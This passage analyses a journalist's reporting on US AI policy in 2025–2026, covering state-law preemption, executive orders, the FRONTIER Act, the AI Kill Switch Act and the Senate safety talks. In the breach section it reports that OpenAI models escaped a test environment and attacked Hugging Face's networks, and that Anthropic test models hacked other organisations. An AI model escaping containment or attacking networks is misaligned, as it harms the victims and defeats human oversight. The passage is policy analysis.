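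Some earlier opponents had softened. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, called the 2025 moratorium "genuinely scary" but saw the new framework as a step forward, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). By then Blackburn was promoting her own federal bill, which her essay *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* presents as an answer to Trump's call for national standards. Her support for a federal bill fits her 2025 objection to blocking state laws before Congress had passed protections for children online.

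Kelley returned to the subject within days in Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI* (2026). At a forum on 24 March, Sacks and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios promoted a single national standard, and Sacks called child safety probably the most salient issue. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Kelley that a child safety package would be harder to pass with a moratorium attached. An unnamed industry source told her there was "no consensus around blanket preemption".

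The article contains a serious error. It says Blackburn led an amendment that "would have placed" a ten-year moratorium on state laws. Her amendment removed the moratorium, as Kelley had correctly reported in July 2025. A reader who saw only the later article would think Blackburn supported the moratorium.

### What changed and what lasted

The language of federal policy changed most clearly. The White House fact sheet *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) says Biden's order was meant to "advance equity and civil rights", among other aims. Trump's documents emphasise dominance and removing barriers, and they use "bias" mainly for political slant. They still address safety, but in March 2026 the most prominent safety aim was protecting children. Kelley also kept covering bias in the older sense, at least for a while. Her story on the GAO's financial AI report appears just below the May 2025 moratorium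 story on her Route Fifty page, so it probably dates from Trump's second term. The GAO works for Congress and doesn't take its priorities from the president.

The federal attitude to state law also changed. Defense One's report on Biden's order mentions no attempt to restrain the states, while Trump's administration repeatedly tried to restrain them. Its approach shifted during his term from a moratorium with no federal rules attached to a proposal that combined preemption with some federal protections.

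Other policies lasted:

- **Federal adoption of AI.** Biden's order promoted it, and agencies appointed chief AI officers. In one of Kelley's 2026 stories, a Commerce Department official warns that failing to adopt AI is a bigger threat than losing jobs to it.
- **Competition with China.** This was already part of the debate around Biden's order. It became the main justification for Trump's policy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the contest "pass/fail" at the signing of the December order.
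- **Research infrastructure.** Kelley reported in 2026 that a new NSF center would help turn the National AI Research Resource, a pilot begun under Biden, into a permanent program.
- **Executive orders.** Both presidents relied on them while Congress failed to pass a comprehensive AI law.

Revoking Biden's order also undid less than it might seem, because agencies had already completed more than 100 of the actions it required. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the advocate Alexandra Reeve Givens saying that "the reports have been written". In MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, she says that the order largely matched Trump's first-term priorities. Reeve Givens supported the order, so she had a reason to stress what the two presidents shared, but Biden did keep Trump's first-term AI orders in force. The larger loss was the requirement that developers report their test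 results.

### The security directives of June 2026

In June 2026, Trump partly returned to testing AI systems before release. An executive order of 2 June authorised the National Security Agency to decide which advanced systems count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a way for developers to submit them for review before release. A national security memorandum of 6 June directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test it rigorously, and banned using advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of Americans.

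Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees the two directives as a turn toward caution. He attributes it partly to models that evaded their guardrails and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model good enough at finding software flaws to help hackers. Trump's June order supports his view because it provides for the government to review the models themselves, whereas Biden made developers share the results of their own tests. But developers can refuse the government's review, while Biden's rule legally required them to report their results.

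The memorandum is weaker evidence of caution. Its surveillance ban covers only conduct that is already unauthorised or unlawful. Another provision restrains contractors more than the government, because it lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare connects this power to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models.

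It is unknown whether Kelley reported either directive. Neither appears in the headlines on her Nextgov/FCW or Route Fifty pages, but the Route Fifty list ends in March 2026 and the Nextgov list starts in August. Her July story on NIST's testing platform describes voluntary model testing as part of Trump's strategy for AI safety, so she had reported the policy's new direction by then. In September she reported that Trump had "redoubled" his pro-AI stance amid calls for a slowdown.

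## How does she report the conflict between innovation and safety?

Nextgov's reports on the launch of the AI RMF in 2023 and the plans of the AI Safety Institute in 2024 presented safety as good for business, because customers were asking for it and the institute wanted guidance to be compatible across countries. Neither article quotes anyone who thought safety work would hold companies back. Kelley's byline on both is unconfirmed, so they show how officials and companies talked about safety, but not how she chose to report it.

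Many politicians still said in 2026 that innovation and safety were compatible. Jay Obernolte's office quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, saying that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Ogles and Ramirez (2026), a Republican and a Democrat who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI that safety, security and innovation "must coexist". But Representative Lori Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that she wanted federal standards to "balance" innovation and safety, which suggests some trade-off between them. The conflict became open in September, when the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown and Trump refused.

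### The breach and the House bills

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack gave lawmakers who wanted binding rules a real incident to cite. Within days after OpenAI confirmed the incident, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to shut down a model immediately, and would let federal officials order a shutdown to prevent catastrophic harm. The announcement from Lieu's office included a supporter's argument that cars can go fast because they have brakes.

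On 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. According to the letter, Anthropic had also announced that its test models had hacked other organisations, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act was already under way before the breach. Its sponsors circulated a draft in June and introduced a revised version in July. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to:

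- publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits;
- keep a framework for managing risks;
- let independent auditors check their compliance;
- report serious safety incidents;
- continue assessing their models during training and after release.

The new requirements would apply only to large developers that spend heavily on AI research. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, presented this as a way to spare startups. The bill would also replace state rules on transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risks with a single national standard.

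Some safety advocates disliked that exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state safeguards and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group still calls the bill better than the June draft.

On 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that it assumed companies would contain their models but did not explain how. He wanted explicit containment guidelines and hoped for a markup in September, when committee members could amend the bill and vote on it. Kelley reports in Defense One that he was looking for ways to require containment by law instead of relying on companies to do it voluntarily. He also supported small AI companies. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment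 on Capitol Hill* that Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding an "Innovators Caucus" to bring such companies into policymaking.

### The Senate in September

Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI with a letter dated 9 September. Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, claimed to have "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He mainly accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing to test after detecting problems and of withholding important details from its own report. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports.

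Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on the same day, calling for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" of AI companies (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He and Hawley pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their existing bill to create a federal program for assessing and monitoring AI systems, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

Warnings from inside the industry were also growing stronger. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that week and said AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

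Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were meanwhile negotiating a separate safety bill, which Semafor's sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Citing people familiar with the matter, Kelley reported that senior members of the Senate Commerce Committee disagreed over safety testing and how to address "catastrophic risk". She doesn't name either side in her headline or summary. Cruz, the committee's chairman, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, are the most likely pair, but Klobuchar also sits on the committee.

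The public positions show what was in dispute:

- **Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune.** Their negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This account comes from a Senate aide and a lobbyist, in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
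- **Cruz.** He later said he wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. In announcing the talks, he emphasised biological and nuclear threats.
- **Cantwell.** She wanted NIST to set safety standards, and government and outside testers to check models continuously against them. Her framework covers loss of control and agents that escape from testing environments, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

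The definition of "catastrophic risk" matters because a bill that covered only biological and nuclear weapons could leave out the Hugging Face breach, which involved neither but had made legislation urgent.

Cantwell's position had also become firmer. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's center for AI standards would develop voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted mandatory reporting and independent audits, with possible civil or criminal penalties.

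### "Pace the frontier"

In mid-September, leaders of large AI companies publicly called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most advanced models. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He then posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Speaker Johnson said more mildly that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

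The roles were reversed a few months earlier. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that Trump had signed a weaker order on AI and cybersecurity after the industry complained that an earlier version went too far. The earlier version called for companies to give the government access to models 90 days before release. The signed order cut this to 30 days and forbade agencies from requiring licences.

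*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies called the companies' warnings exaggerated or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest is partly reasonable, since a national standard could free large developers from varied state laws. But IAPP reports that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory federal requirements and supporting some state legislation, and that it favoured global standards even if these slowed its models' progress. OpenAI would have little reason to ask for these if it only wanted weaker rules.

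The companies asking for a slowdown were among those with the most to gain from faster AI development, and both parties in Congress had members who wanted new rules. Kelley's headline and the summary under it nonetheless make the dispute look like innovation against safety. In the headline, Trump "redoubles" his pro-AI stance, and the summary describes the companies' call as "reinvigorating the debate" over regulation.

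Those members had trouble getting floor votes. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of the eleven. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November election. Kelley covered four Democrats' demand that he cancel the recess.

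The Senate talks also stalled. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. The White House unveiled its voluntary accord with AI companies the same day. Thune was still working on a bill in early October, when Cantwell, who was not part of his negotiations, released her framework, which contained principles but no legislative text.

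### Stories with more than two sides

Some of Kelley's stories from these weeks don't fit the conflict between innovation and safety. In one, Matheus Passos, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, considers falling behind by not adopting AI a worse economic danger than losing jobs to it. Making models safer would not directly address either danger.

One of her weekly roundups includes a proposed ban on superintelligent AI, which goes much further than the FRONTIER Act. The Act looks like a compromise by comparison, because it would let companies keep building more powerful models as long as they met its requirements. The same roundup lists a proposal for AI oversight at the Pentagon.

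In another story, a company wanted limits and the government refused. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Kelley reported in August that a judge in Northern California had found the designation "illegal and baseless" and an act of "unlawful retaliation".

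On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the two designations rest on different laws, so the second ruling did not overturn the first. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic could therefore claim to be protecting safety by restricting how the military used its models, while the Pentagon could claim to be doing so by guarding against a supplier that might interfere with them.

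### How Kelley frames the conflict

Headlines are a poor guide to Kelley's framing. Her August story about Subramanyam ran under two different headlines. The Defense One headline, "Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act," leaves out his party. The Nextgov headline, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), makes containment sound more like a Democratic cause, although three of the bill's six original sponsors are Republicans.

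The articles themselves are better evidence. Three of her earlier stories, on federal attempts to restrain state AI laws, are useful to compare with the August one.

| Kelley's article | Arguing for fewer rules | Arguing for more rules or keeping existing ones | Harms mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI moratorium, May 2025 | Rich McCormick | A letter from more than 140 consumer groups | Algorithmic discrimination |
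| Senate vote, July 2025 | Ted Cruz | Marsha Blackburn, Ed Markey, Alexandra Reeve Givens | Harms to children and creators, deepfakes |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Three supporters of the order | Two opponents of the order | Harms to children, fraud, privacy |
| Containment, August 2026 | Nobody | Suhas Subramanyam, Ian Reynolds | Loss of control, cyberattacks |

Kelley tends to open with whoever has just acted or spoken. Her December story starts with Trump's order restraining state laws, and her August story starts with a Democrat's proposal to restrain AI companies. This is normal in news writing and doesn't show that she favours either side, but it means whoever makes an announcement usually gets to define the problem first.

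In the August story, unlike the other three, nobody challenges the main speaker. Subramanyam asks for containment rules, and Ian Reynolds, a policy manager at Hugging Face, asks for better disclosure. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, so his support isn't surprising. The article includes no response from OpenAI and no one who worries that detailed containment rules would be costly or quickly become outdated. This is probably partly because Kelley was reporting remarks from a think-tank event. But she could have added a statement from OpenAI or a critic, as she added opposing views to her reports on McCormick and Trump's order.

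More importantly, the August article describes the FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports but never mentions that the bill would override some state rules. Kelley had been covering the fight over state laws for more than a year, and this preemption was one of the main objections to the bill. Leaving it out makes the bill look like a set of new restrictions on AI companies, when it also offers them the preemption they wanted.

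Nextgov's report on the AI Kill Switch Act has a similar balance, although Kelley may not have written it. It quotes Lieu, Trahan and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who all want stronger rules, but it quotes no opponents. It quotes only one word from OpenAI, "unprecedented", and reports the company's promise to keep reviewing the incident and sharing its findings.

CFO Dive, covering the same bill, gave OpenAI's account much more room, quoting its statements that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities" and that it was strengthening its containment and monitoring. These statements make OpenAI look more cooperative, though a company under pressure would be expected to make them. Nextgov instead explained that the secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce and the director of national intelligence could order a shutdown. That suits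 an audience of federal officials, some of whom might have to carry out the order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), also written for people who follow Congress, mentions the Homeland Security department's power in the line under its headline.

The harms Kelley covers have changed too. Bias and child safety were prominent in her stories about state laws, but neither appears in the 20 headlines and summaries on her Nextgov page from August and September 2026. Four of those entries cover models escaping control or catastrophic risk, and another covers the FBI's concerns about AI-driven crime. The story about Passos presents job losses as the smaller danger. The breach accounts for much of this change. The outlet may also account for some of it, because most of her stories on bias and children come from Route Fifty, whose readers work for the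 state and local governments that write and enforce laws on those harms.
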